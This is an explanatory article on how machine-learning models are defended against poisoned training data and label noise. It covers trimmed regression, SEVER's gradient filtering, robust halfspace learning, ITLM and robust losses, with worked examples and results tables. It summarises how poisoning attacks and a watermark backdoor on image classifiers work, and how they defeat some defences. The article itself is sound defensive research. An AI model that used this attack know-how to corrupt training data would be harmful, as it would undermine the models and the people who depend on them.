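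Smaller starting subsets also improve the odds. The most popular algorithm for least trimmed squares, Rousseeuw and van Driessen's FAST-LTS, uses the same fit-and-keep rounds but begins each search with only as many examples as it takes to determine the model. According to *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2016), it runs a few rounds from each of many such starts, continues with the most promising ones until they settle, and returns the fit with the lowest loss. A line through the origin needs only one example. Each of the four clean points gives slope 1 immediately, so only a start from (10,0) fails, and a handful of random starts would almost certainly find the true line.

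This advantage fades as models grow. With 20% poison, the chance that a random start contains only clean examples is about 0.8^d for a model with d parameters. That is about 1% for 20 parameters and one in five billion for 100. A start with some poison can still lead to the right answer, but Mount and colleagues note that FAST-LTS, though it does well in practice, does not guarantee the quality of its final fit.

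### What the theorem promises

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the damage that poison can do to a trimmed fit. Let a be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and let L be the loss that ordinary training would reach on the clean data alone. If a is below 1, the model with the smallest possible trimmed loss has a mean squared error of at most

(1 + a/(1 − a)) × L

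on some set of clean examples that contains at least a share 1 − a of them all.

The proof has two steps. First, the full set of clean examples is one of the subsets the defender could have retained, so the smallest average trimmed loss cannot exceed L. Second, at least a share 1 − a of the chosen subset is clean. Squared errors are never negative, so the clean examples' total error cannot exceed the whole subset's. Averaging over only the clean examples therefore raises the bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a), which equals 1 + a/(1 − a).

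At a = 20% the factor is 1.25. Because a compares the poison with the clean data and not with the whole training set, this corresponds to a poison rate ε of only 16.7%. Written in terms of ε, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε):

| Poison rate ε | Poison per clean example, a | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 16.7% | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.00 |

The factor grows without limit as ε approaches one half, which is also the breakdown point. The theorem is unusually general because it holds for any choice of poison and any distribution of clean data.

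The theorem's main weakness is that it holds for the global minimum of the trimmed loss, while TRIM is guaranteed to reach only a local one. In the five-point example, the clean loss L is 0, so the global minimum must fit at least three of the four clean points perfectly. TRIM instead gets stuck at a fit that misses all four.

The bound also leaves out some of the clean examples, and those may be the important ones. Suppose that the clean data are three copies of (0,0) and one point at (10,10), and that the attacker adds (10,−10). Training can reach a loss of 0 by dropping either the poison, which gives slope 1, or the clean point (10,10), which gives slope −1. Both fits satisfy the theorem because they are perfect on at least three of the four clean examples, but the second predicts −10 where the correct value is 10. Jagielski and colleagues reason that when a is small, the error on most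 of the clean data should be close to the error on all of it. That is plausible when many examples carry the same information, but much less so when a few rare ones determine the answer.

### Tests on house prices, loans and drug doses

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three public data sets. The models predicted house prices, loan interest rates, and the dose of the blood thinner warfarin each patient needed. The researchers took 1,400 records from each data set, used a third for training, and added poison at rates from 4 to 20%.

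Their strongest attack made the poison by copying random training examples and moving each label to the opposite end of its permitted range. It then adjusted the inputs, and usually the labels too, step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error, retraining the model as it went. The most damaging version raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

With 20% poison and no defence, the attack on LASSO, a common type of linear regression, changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, at least 139% for half of them, and at least 359% for one in ten. With 8% poison, it changed the dose by at least 75% for half the patients.

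Older defences did badly. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, by 60. Switching to the Huber loss made the error another 3.28 times larger. RANSAC, which fits the model to random samples until it finds a fit with few outliers, left an error 4.66 times that of the clean model. TRIM usually came within 1% of the clean model's error and ran in about 0.02 seconds on the house-price data.

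These results are much better than the five-point example suggests, probably in part because of the rules of the test. Every poisoned input and label had to stay within the range of the clean data, which ruled out points as remote as (10,0). The attacker also designed the poison to harm ordinary regression and did not adapt it to TRIM. Poisoned labels do more harm to ordinary regression the farther they are from the correct line, but that distance also makes them easy for TRIM to detect once its model is roughly right. The 2018 experiments therefore showed that trimming could defeat strong attacks designed for undefended models, but not that it could defeat an attacker who expected trimming.

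### Guessing the poison rate wrong

These tests also gave TRIM an advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned examples. A real defender does not know this number, and may not even know whether an attack has taken place.

Dropping too few examples can be worse than dropping none. Suppose the attacker adds two copies of (10,0) to the four clean points and the defender drops only one example. Dropping one copy of the poison leaves a loss of 23.08, while dropping (4,4) leaves a loss of 13.08. A solver that finds the best subset therefore discards the clean point, and the slope falls to 0.065. Ordinary least squares on all six points gives 0.130, which is closer to the true slope of 1.

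Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured how a wrong guess of the poisoning rate affects TRIM's error on the same three data sets. They poisoned 4% of each data set and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10%. The error on new data was lowest when the guess was right and rose when it was too low or too high. Low guesses left poison in the training set, while high guesses removed honest examples. Because the removed examples were the ones the model fitted worst, the remaining data no longer represented the cases on which the model would later be used.

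A remedy called iTrim runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the amount of poison and tracks the loss on the retained examples. While some poison remains, each larger guess removes examples with very large errors, so the loss falls steeply. Once the poison is gone, further trimming removes only clean examples with ordinary errors, and the loss levels off. iTrim chooses the first guess at which the loss has almost stopped falling. The defender still has to set the threshold for this, but values between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well when all inputs and labels were on a scale from 0 to 1.

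Tuning the guess on held-out data, as is usual for such a setting, would be unreliable here because the defender has only one data set, and any part set aside may also contain poison.

Müller and colleagues compared the two methods on 26 data sets with seven types of regression model. The attack, called Flip, took real examples whose labels were near one end of the range and moved those labels to the other end. At a poison rate of 4%, it doubled the mean squared error of most models. TRIM was given a fixed guess of 14% for the poison rate, to imitate a cautious defender, and iTrim could search for the rate up to the same value. Both reduced the damage, but iTrim was more consistent, and its advantage was greatest when the true rate was far below 14%.

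They also returned to the warfarin data, this time with only 2% poison. The data set came from 59 contributors who supplied 1.7% of it each on average, so a single dishonest contributor could plausibly add that much. The table shows the mean absolute error of the predicted dose for some of the models:

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
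| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |

A prediction counted as acceptable if it was within 20% of the correct dose. For the typical model, the attack reduced the number of patients with an acceptable prediction by 21%, and iTrim reversed almost all of that reduction.

Huber regression worked well on its own in this test, although it had failed badly in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues. This is probably because Flip changes only the labels of real examples, while the earlier attack also chose high-leverage inputs to do the most damage.

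iTrim depends on a sharp bend in the loss curve, and Flip produces one because it moves labels to the opposite extreme. The bend disappears if the model fits the poison about as well as the clean data. This can happen when the model is flexible, as a neural network is, or when the attacker designs the poison to be fitted well. When *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested TRIM and other defences against poison designed this way, most of them left the model worse off than no defence.

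## Weighting examples by their pull on the model

TRIM fails on the five points because it ranks examples by their residuals, and after the least-squares fit the honest point (4,4) has a larger residual than the poisoned point (10,0). An example's pull is its residual times its input, which is 12.3 for (4,4) and 23.1 for (10,0). A rule that removes the example with the largest pull therefore removes the poisoned point, and the next fit has slope 1.

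An example's pull on the model is proportional to the size of its gradient, which measures how steeply its loss changes with each parameter. A poisoned example can do harm even if its loss is small, but it cannot change the parameters if its gradient is zero.

The size of a single gradient is still not a reliable way to find poisoned examples. If the data contain two copies of the poisoned point (10,0), they influence the model together, and each pulls with only 13.0. The honest point (4,4) pulls with 13.9, so the rule removes it instead. In a model with many parameters, however, poisoned examples that act together must also pull in a similar direction, and a defender can look for that.

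### SEVER and the direction of greatest variance

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a defence on this idea. SEVER wraps around an ordinary training procedure:

1. Train the model on the current examples without any protection.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these centred gradients vary most.
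4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. Stop if the scores add up to less than a threshold. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and remove every example that reaches it.
6. Go back to step 1 with the remaining examples.

Because the cut-off is random, an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If the poison accounts for most of the total score, SEVER removes more poison than clean data on average. The five-point data has only one direction, so the scores are the squared pulls, and the poison has 72% of the total. The first round always removes the poison and sometimes removes (4,4) too, which does no harm because the other clean points give the same line.

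Step 3 is especially important in larger models. Suppose a model has 500 parameters and clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical clean gradient has length √500, or about 22. An attacker who controls 5% of the data gives every poisoned example a gradient of length 10, all in the same direction. These gradients are shorter than typical clean ones, so a filter based on length would miss them. But they raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 6, which lets SEVER find that direction. Along it, the poisoned examples score about 100 and a typical clean example scores about 1.

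SEVER's guarantee assumes that the clean examples, at least a share 1 − ε of the total, have gradients whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. The average of these gradients must also be within σ√ε of the average over the true distribution. With probability at least 0.9, SEVER then returns parameters at which the true average loss is nearly flat, meaning that its gradient is no longer than a constant times σ√ε plus any error left by the training procedure. If the loss is convex and the parameters stay within a ball of radius r, the true loss is within about σ√ε × r of its minimum. For a neural network, whose loss is not convex, a nearly flat point may still be a poor solution.

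Neither bound grows with the number of parameters d. Simple outlier removal can tolerate a poison rate of only about 1/√d, according to Diakonikolas and colleagues.

The square root of ε comes from poison that a variance test cannot detect. If every poisoned gradient has length σ/√ε in the same direction, the poison adds ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance in that direction, which is no more than clean data may have. It still shifts the average gradient by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, or a tenth of a standard deviation when 1% of the data is poisoned.

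### Tests on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of SEVER that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds. They compared it with no defence and with four rules that remove examples based on the input's distance from the average, the loss, the gradient's length, or the centred gradient's length.

The regression test used a drug-discovery data set with 3,084 training examples and 410 inputs per example. The poison consisted of near-copies of a single point, placed to cancel the relationship between inputs and labels in the clean data. Ridge regression then learned weights close to zero and gave the same prediction for every example. The spam test trained an SVM on 4,137 emails from Enron, with 5,116 inputs each.

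| Test | Clean data | SEVER | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug data, 10% poison, mean squared error | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam, 1% poison, error rate | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43 to 20.48% |

In the regression test, most of the other rules did worse than no defence. The poison's scores lay well inside the range of the clean scores, so these rules mostly removed clean examples and left the poison with more influence.

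The spam figure for SEVER is its worst result over 96 settings of the attack. With 3% poison, the worst error rose to 13.53% because two rounds of removal were not enough. After the first fit, some poisoned examples had no gradient under the hinge loss because the SVM classified them correctly with a margin above 1. The model started to misclassify these examples, which gave them high scores, only after SEVER had removed other poisoned examples. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks for which two rounds had not been enough.

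The tests favoured SEVER in one respect, because the researchers used the true poison rate to decide how many examples to remove. But they also tuned their attack settings against SEVER, and it still beat the alternatives. Later attacks have defeated it. Diakonikolas and colleagues also point out that real data often vary widely in a few directions. The bound σ² must then be large, which weakens the guarantee.

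### The best possible rate for convex losses

Without a stronger assumption than bounded variance, no method can improve on the σ√ε in SEVER's bound by more than a constant factor. Gao and colleagues proved this for robust stochastic convex optimisation, the problem of minimising a convex average loss over the true distribution when an attacker has replaced a share ε of the sample. They also gave algorithms that reach the optimum up to logarithmic factors. With n examples and an allowed parameter region of diameter D, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

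D × (σ√ε + σ√(d/n))

The first term is the effect of the poison and the second is the usual effect of limited data. Collecting more data at the same poison rate shrinks only the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal at n = d/ε, which is 10,000 examples for a model with 100 parameters and 1% poison.

SEVER's analysis requires far more examples. Gao and colleagues corrected its original sample size to about dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, where L limits how far any clean example's gradient can be from the average. If L is ten times σ, the same model needs about 2 million examples. Normally distributed data may have no such limit, in which case the required number of examples is infinite.

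Their main algorithm runs gradient descent, but at each step it replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate, computed after a filter removes examples whose gradients stand out in a direction of high variance. SEVER's proof needs one set of clean examples that behaves well at every parameter setting. Gao and colleagues allow a different set for each parameter setting and check only a finite grid of settings, so they need the average loss to be smooth but not the loss of each example.

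Diakonikolas and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for linear classifiers trained with the hinge or logistic loss. The excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at a poison rate of 1%, ignoring constants. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives a bound of the same order for an SVM that must also withstand a shift in the data after training.

### Soft outlier removal and the reweighted hinge loss

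These bounds are on the loss, but users of a classifier care about its error rate. Shen's 2025 paper bounds the error rate directly for a linear classifier trained with a weighted hinge loss.

If the inputs have length about 1 and all the poison points the same way, its total pull under the hinge loss is about εn. A clean example may contribute as little as γ towards the correct boundary, where γ is the distance between clean examples and that boundary. The clean data is therefore guaranteed to outweigh the poison only if ε is below about γ, which is the tolerance of an ordinary SVM in this setting.

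Shen's algorithm weakens the poison before training. It first discards examples with extremely large inputs and then looks for a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the others, subject to two conditions:

- The weights add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the share of poison.
- In every direction w of length 1, the weighted variance (1/n) × Σ qᵢ(w·xᵢ)² is at most a limit σ̄² set from the expected spread of the clean data.

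This step is soft outlier removal. Suitable weights exist, because giving every clean example weight 1 and every poisoned one weight 0 meets both conditions. Finding suitable weights is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time without knowing which examples are clean. The solution may use other weights and leave some poisoned examples at full weight. But poison that pulls strongly in one direction also creates a large variance in that direction, so the second condition limits its combined pull to σ̄√ξ × n.

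In Shen's setting, σ̄ is about 1/√d, and γ is too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The limit on the poison's pull therefore shrinks along with the pull of the clean data, and the tolerated poison rate no longer depends on the margin.

The algorithm then minimises the weighted hinge loss, Σ qᵢ × max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), over weight vectors w of length at most 1/γ. The proof of accuracy starts with an input that the final classifier gets wrong and the clean examples whose margins are close to that input's. These neighbours all pull the classifier towards the correct boundary. If there are enough of them, their combined pull exceeds any the poison can exert, so the classifier could not have minimised the loss. The classifier must therefore be correct on every input with enough clean neighbours.

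Soft outlier removal predates this use. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, describes an algorithm by Awasthi, Balcan and Long that applies it in a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm collects examples from a narrower band around the current decision boundary, reweights them and trains again. The poison rate it tolerates is proportional to the target error, so reducing the target error to a tenth also reduces the tolerated poison rate to a tenth. Shen's 2025 algorithm reweights only once.

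### A tolerated poison rate of one in four billion

The theorem assumes that a linear boundary separates the clean classes with margin γ, and that the clean inputs come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, which are single-peaked and include the normal distribution. Each distribution in the mixture must have variance at most 1/d in every direction and a centre at most 2γ from the origin. If γ is at least 16 log(2/τ)/√d for a target error τ, and the poison rate is at most 2⁻³², the algorithm reaches an error of at most τ with high probability.

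A rate of 2⁻³² is about one example in 4.3 billion. For 100 inputs, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires roughly 840 billion training examples, of which about 195 may be poisoned. The margin condition is just as strict. No cluster has a standard deviation above 1/√d in any direction, so a margin of 16 log(2/τ)/√d puts every clean example at least 85 times that maximum from the boundary.

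The theorem matters because its algorithm was the first efficient one for this problem to tolerate a constant poison rate, 2⁻³², that does not shrink with the target error, the margin or the number of inputs. The theorem also shows that a convex loss can avoid the limits that Long and Servedio proved, given suitable weights and well-behaved clean data. Shen made little effort to optimise the constant, and the proof's final condition, 1/256 ≥ 64√ε, holds for rates up to 2⁻²⁸.

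Later work has raised the rate. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, adapted the method to classifiers that depend on only a few of many inputs, which reduces the number of examples needed. They prove a rate of 2⁻²⁸ but say that careful work on the constants would give 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or one example in 2,048 for two clusters.

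Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, replaced soft weights with clustering. Their algorithm groups the inputs, removes every example whose label differs from the majority in its group, and minimises the ordinary hinge loss on the rest. For k classes it tolerates a poison rate of 1/(4096k²), even when the attacker can replace clean examples as well as add false ones. The rate for two classes is 0.006%, which is about 260,000 times Shen's constant but far below the 1 to 20% used in most experiments. The classes must again be very well separated.

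### Why a limit on variance leaves room for poison

Shen conceded that the approach could not get close to the ideal limit of one half. Shen also found it unnatural that a lower target error should require a wider margin, since the margin is a property of the data, whereas the defender chooses the target. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traced both problems to the use of variance to detect outliers.

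In Li's example, the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction. An attacker places one example in 10,000 at a distance of 100 from the mean in that direction. This shifts the mean by only 0.01 and adds 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the variance, which is no more than the clean data contribute. But the average fourth power rises by 0.0001 × 100⁴ = 10,000, while for clean data of this kind it is a small constant, so a limit on the average fourth power would expose the poison.

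Li extends this to limits on the average of any even power 2t of the data. The most poison that can hide at a point is the highest probability that any distribution with the same averages of every power up to 2t could have there. For variance alone, this is 1/(1 + c²/σ²) at distance c from the mean, or almost exactly one in 10,000 in the example. More data do not help, because the poison can hide even when the true averages are known exactly.

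Li shows that this defeats the actual algorithm by constructing clean data with two small, distant clusters and adding poison at the same places, one poisoned example for every two clean ones. A program that sets weights from the inputs and their variance cannot distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones there, and the poison keeps a pull of order √ε × n. The square root greatly lowers the poisoning rate that Shen's proof tolerates, because a condition of the form √ε ≤ 2⁻¹⁴ allows a rate of only 2⁻²⁸.

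Limiting the 2t-th powers reduces the pull to order ε^(1 − 1/(2t)) × n, where ε is the poison rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, moving from squares to fourth powers reduces the factor multiplying n from 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants. But the constant in the bound and the exponent in the running time both grow with t. For any t, the tolerated poison rate is at most a quarter of the share of clean data that the proof can guarantee around a typical example, so higher powers do not bring it close to one half.

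Li's second barrier concerns the margin. The proof must establish that clean data surround almost every clean example, including those far from the centre, and low powers give too little information about remote regions. Reaching a target error τ therefore requires either powers that grow with log(1/τ), which greatly increase the running time, or a margin of at least order √log(1/τ)/√d.

Both barriers apply only to methods that learn about the clean data through such averages in a single step. Li also proves that every algorithm has an error of at least ε/(2(1 − ε)) on some data with about 1/ε clusters. This result does not contradict Shen's theorem, which allows at most 64 clusters.

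Other algorithms avoid the barriers and do not need a margin. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that repeatedly removes examples on which some polynomial takes suspiciously large values. For a linear classifier and normally distributed inputs, it reaches an error of 2ε + τ. The factor is 2 because a classifier that fits the corrupted data well may misclassify as many of the remaining clean examples as there are poisoned ones, plus every example the attacker deleted.

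Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced this to the optimal ε + τ by letting the classifier make some of its predictions at random. The algorithm needs a separate set of clean, unlabelled inputs. Its running time for a linear classifier is polynomial in the number of inputs d for any fixed τ, but the exponent grows roughly as 1/τ², which is 100 when τ is 10%.

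## Neural networks that can fit every example

A straight line cannot pass through both (10,0) and the four clean points, so at least one example always has a residual that a defence can use. Large neural networks, however, can memorise a data set even when its labels are completely random, as Zhang and Sabuncu point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). Once a network has memorised a poisoned example, the example's loss and gradient are both close to zero, so a capped loss, a trimming quota and a gradient filter will all leave it in the training set.

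### Wrong labels take longer to learn

Before that point, the loss can still help distinguish clean examples from bad ones. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) measured how well a network fitted its clean and bad examples after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Two tests used CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, either at random or systematically, with all the mislabelled images of a class given the same wrong label. They also tested a backdoor with 250 watermarked images, and an image generator trained on handwritten digits mixed with pictures of clothing. In all four cases, the network fitted the clean examples better in the early epochs.

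Zhang and Sabuncu saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors. The average probability that the network gave to the wrong labels stayed low at first, then rose quickly as the network began to memorise them.

A likely reason is that thousands of correctly labelled trucks pull the parameters in similar directions, while trucks with random wrong labels pull towards nine different classes and largely cancel out. The network can fit the mislabelled trucks only one at a time. Shen and Sanghavi leave open the full explanation for neural networks.

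Several popular methods for noisy labels depend on this delay. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to learn from, which makes a network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the distribution of losses, one for clean examples and one for noisy ones. Other methods average the loss or margin over many epochs and then retrain, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025).

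*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that co-teaching and DivideMix fail in the same high-noise settings, because both rely on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones. Co-teaching also needs an estimate of the share of corrupted examples. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns astronomical detections, warns that its selection rule may discard informative examples of real events.

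### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Shen and Sanghavi's own method, iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM), alternates between selecting and fitting examples as TRIM does, with changes that suit a neural network:

1. Train the network on all the data, but stop after a few epochs.
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the share α with the smallest losses.
3. Reset the network to random parameters and train it on the retained examples, again stopping early.
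4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then train fully on the retained examples.

Stopping early matters because a fully trained network may already have memorised the bad examples. The reset makes training less likely to get stuck in a bad local minimum.

The main theorem about ITLM covers linear regression with errors in the labels only. Clean labels follow a linear rule with random noise of size σ, while corrupted labels can take any value. The share of clean examples must exceed some constant, and the share of examples that ITLM retains must be smaller than the clean share. With high probability, each round then at least halves the distance between the fitted and the true parameters, apart from an error proportional to σ. If the corrupted labels are random, progress speeds up as the fit improves.

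The condition on the retained share limits how extreme the retained corrupted labels can be. If ITLM keeps fewer examples than are clean, each corrupted example it keeps has displaced a clean one whose loss is at least as large. The corrupted labels it keeps are therefore no further from the current fit than some clean labels are, and as the fit approaches the truth, that distance shrinks to the size of the noise. If ITLM kept more examples than are clean, it would have to include some corrupted labels however extreme they were.

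More data does not remove the remaining error, because corrupted labels within the range of the noise always look acceptable. In Shen and Sanghavi's simulations with large noise, the error stopped falling as the sample grew.

The theorem also excludes high leverage, because it assumes that every large enough subset of the examples determines the parameters about equally well. The five-point data do not meet this assumption. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who can choose inputs.

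On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi set the retained share five percentage points below the true share of clean labels. The table shows accuracy on clean test images:

| Wrong labels | No defence | ITLM | Trained on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 30% random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 50% random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70% random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
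| 20% systematic | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 40% systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

Systematic label errors do more harm than the same number of random ones, because wrong labels that agree with one another give the network a pattern to learn. With no defence, systematic errors in 40% of the labels lowered accuracy more than random errors in 50% of them.

A guess that is five points too low barely reduces accuracy, but a worse one can reduce it sharply when few labels are correct. On a small set of handwritten digits with only 30% correct labels, ITLM reached 84.5% accuracy when the guess was five points too low and 68.0% when it was 15 points too low. Training with no defence gave 80.9%.

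The backdoor test used images with an X- or L-shaped watermark, mislabelled as the target class. They made up 5% of that class and about 0.5% of all training images, and ITLM kept 98% of the data. Without a defence, the network put 96.3 to 98.1% of watermarked test images into the target class. With ITLM, this fell to 0.1 to 1.3%, and ordinary accuracy stayed near 90%. The defence worked poorly without early stopping. It also relies on the network learning the watermark late, but networks learn some backdoors early and with low loss.

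### Losses that tolerate random label noise

Another way to deal with wrong labels is to choose a loss whose minimum they do not move. A loss is called noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises its average on clean data also minimises it on noisy data. Zhang and Sabuncu build on a result by Ghosh and colleagues, who proved that this holds for symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if, for every input and every classifier, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C:

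ℓ(f(x), 1) + ℓ(f(x), 2) + … + ℓ(f(x), k) = C

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes. The expected loss on an example with true label y is then

(1 − η) × ℓ(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) × (C − ℓ(f(x), y))

= (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + ηC/(k − 1)

This is the clean loss times a fixed factor, plus a constant. The same classifier minimises both losses as long as the factor is positive, which requires η to be below (k − 1)/k, or 90% for ten classes.

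Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. It is unbounded, and it is not symmetric, which means that its sum over all possible labels depends on the network's output. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 − p, ignoring a constant factor. It is symmetric because the probabilities of the k classes add up to 1, so its sum over all labels is always k − 1. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, spread evenly over the other classes, the expected noisy MAE is 0.556 times the clean one plus 0.4.

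This property is weaker than it may seem. Talak and colleagues object that the definition assumes a particular distribution of outliers and ignores the limited size of real data sets. By the same definition, even the squared loss in regression is noise-tolerant if the errors average to zero.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Networks are also hard to train with MAE. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with MAE for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with no wrong labels. Its best test accuracy was 38.3%, while the same network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

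The difference arises because an example's gradient under MAE is p times its gradient under cross-entropy, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. If p is 0.01, the gradient is only 1% as large. This reduces the influence of wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of most correct labels early in training, when the network gives them a low probability too.

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise called generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

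(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

It becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and MAE at q = 1. Its gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy. The table shows how much of an example's ordinary pull remains:

| Probability given to the label | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

GCE is a bounded loss for neural networks, since it cannot exceed 1/q, or about 1.43 at q = 0.7. They also tested a truncated version that ignores an example while p is below 0.5. At the start of training on ten classes, this would exclude nearly every example, so they trained on all the CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs before excluding any, and then updated the selection every ten epochs.

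The next table gives test accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong. In the last column, the wrong labels follow a pattern a careless person might produce, such as labelling trucks as cars or confusing cats with dogs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, random errors | CIFAR-100, random errors | CIFAR-10, similar classes confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 48.2% | 80.1% |
| MAE | 67.0% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
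| GCE | 87.1% | 61.8% | 76.7% |
| Truncated GCE | 87.6% | 62.6% | 82.3% |

GCE is clearly better than cross-entropy when label errors are random, but worse when similar classes are mislabelled as each other. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may then become confident in wrong labels, and GCE gives nearly full weight to examples whose labels the network predicts confidently.

The weight depends only on p, so this robustness also reduces the influence of correct examples. An unusual but correctly labelled truck with p = 0.01 keeps just 4% of its influence. If the training set contains many similar trucks, training on them together raises p and restores that influence. A rare kind of truck has few similar examples to raise its p, so the network may learn it late or not at all.

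The problem grows with the number of classes. An untrained network spreads its probability over all of them, so under GCE a typical example starts with about 20% of its ordinary weight when there are ten classes, 4% when there are 100 and 0.8% when there are 1,000. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) attributes the poor fit of robust losses to these small starting weights. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023) finds that learning slows at 100 classes and becomes negligible on WebVision, a set of web images in 1,000 classes.

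In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) blame the fact that GCE is not convex in the scores a network produces before converting them into probabilities. They changed the conversion to match the loss, which makes the problem convex. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random errors, accuracy was 42.3% with cross-entropy, 51.4% with GCE and 52.7% with the new version. On CIFAR-10, the new version was no better than GCE.

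However, because the new version is convex, an example with a badly wrong label keeps its full influence on training. This does little harm when random errors cancel out, but the new version lacks the feature of GCE that would matter most against an attacker.

### Rockafellian relaxation

GCE sets an example's weight by a fixed formula. Rockafellian relaxation instead chooses the weights as part of the optimisation. Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2023) developed it in *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* for making decisions based on slightly wrong data.

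One of their examples shows how fragile such decisions can be. The task is to choose x between 0 and 1 to minimise the average of ξx + ½(1 − x), where ξ is a random quantity. If ξ is always 0, the best choice is x = 1. But if one record in 1,000 wrongly gives ξ as 1,000, the average of ξ becomes 1 and the best choice switches to x = 0. Preparing for even worse data would only make x = 1 look less attractive. Royset and colleagues therefore optimise jointly over the decision and a favourable change to the data.

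Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, applied this idea to neural networks. Training searches for the network's parameters and for a weight vᵢ for each of the n examples that minimise

Σ vᵢℓᵢ + (γ/2) × Σ |vᵢ − 1/n|

where ℓᵢ is the loss of example i. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term is a charge for moving them away from equality.

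For a fixed network, moving all of one example's weight to the best-fitted example reduces the weighted loss by (ℓᵢ − ℓ_min)/n and adds a penalty of γ/n. The method therefore gives weight zero to every example whose loss ℓᵢ is more than γ above the smallest loss, ℓ_min. This is equivalent to capping every loss at γ above the smallest one, so the method is closely related to the truncated losses used in regression. In Royset and colleagues' example, it restores the choice x = 1 for any γ below 500.

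The algorithm alternates between training for several epochs on the weighted examples and updating the examples' weights, which can move only part of the way to their new values. A defender who has an estimate of the share of wrong labels can set γ so that the method drops that share of the examples.

Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and supplied the true share of random wrong labels:

| Training method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
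|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 87.0% | 81.9% |
| Cross-entropy with relaxation | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
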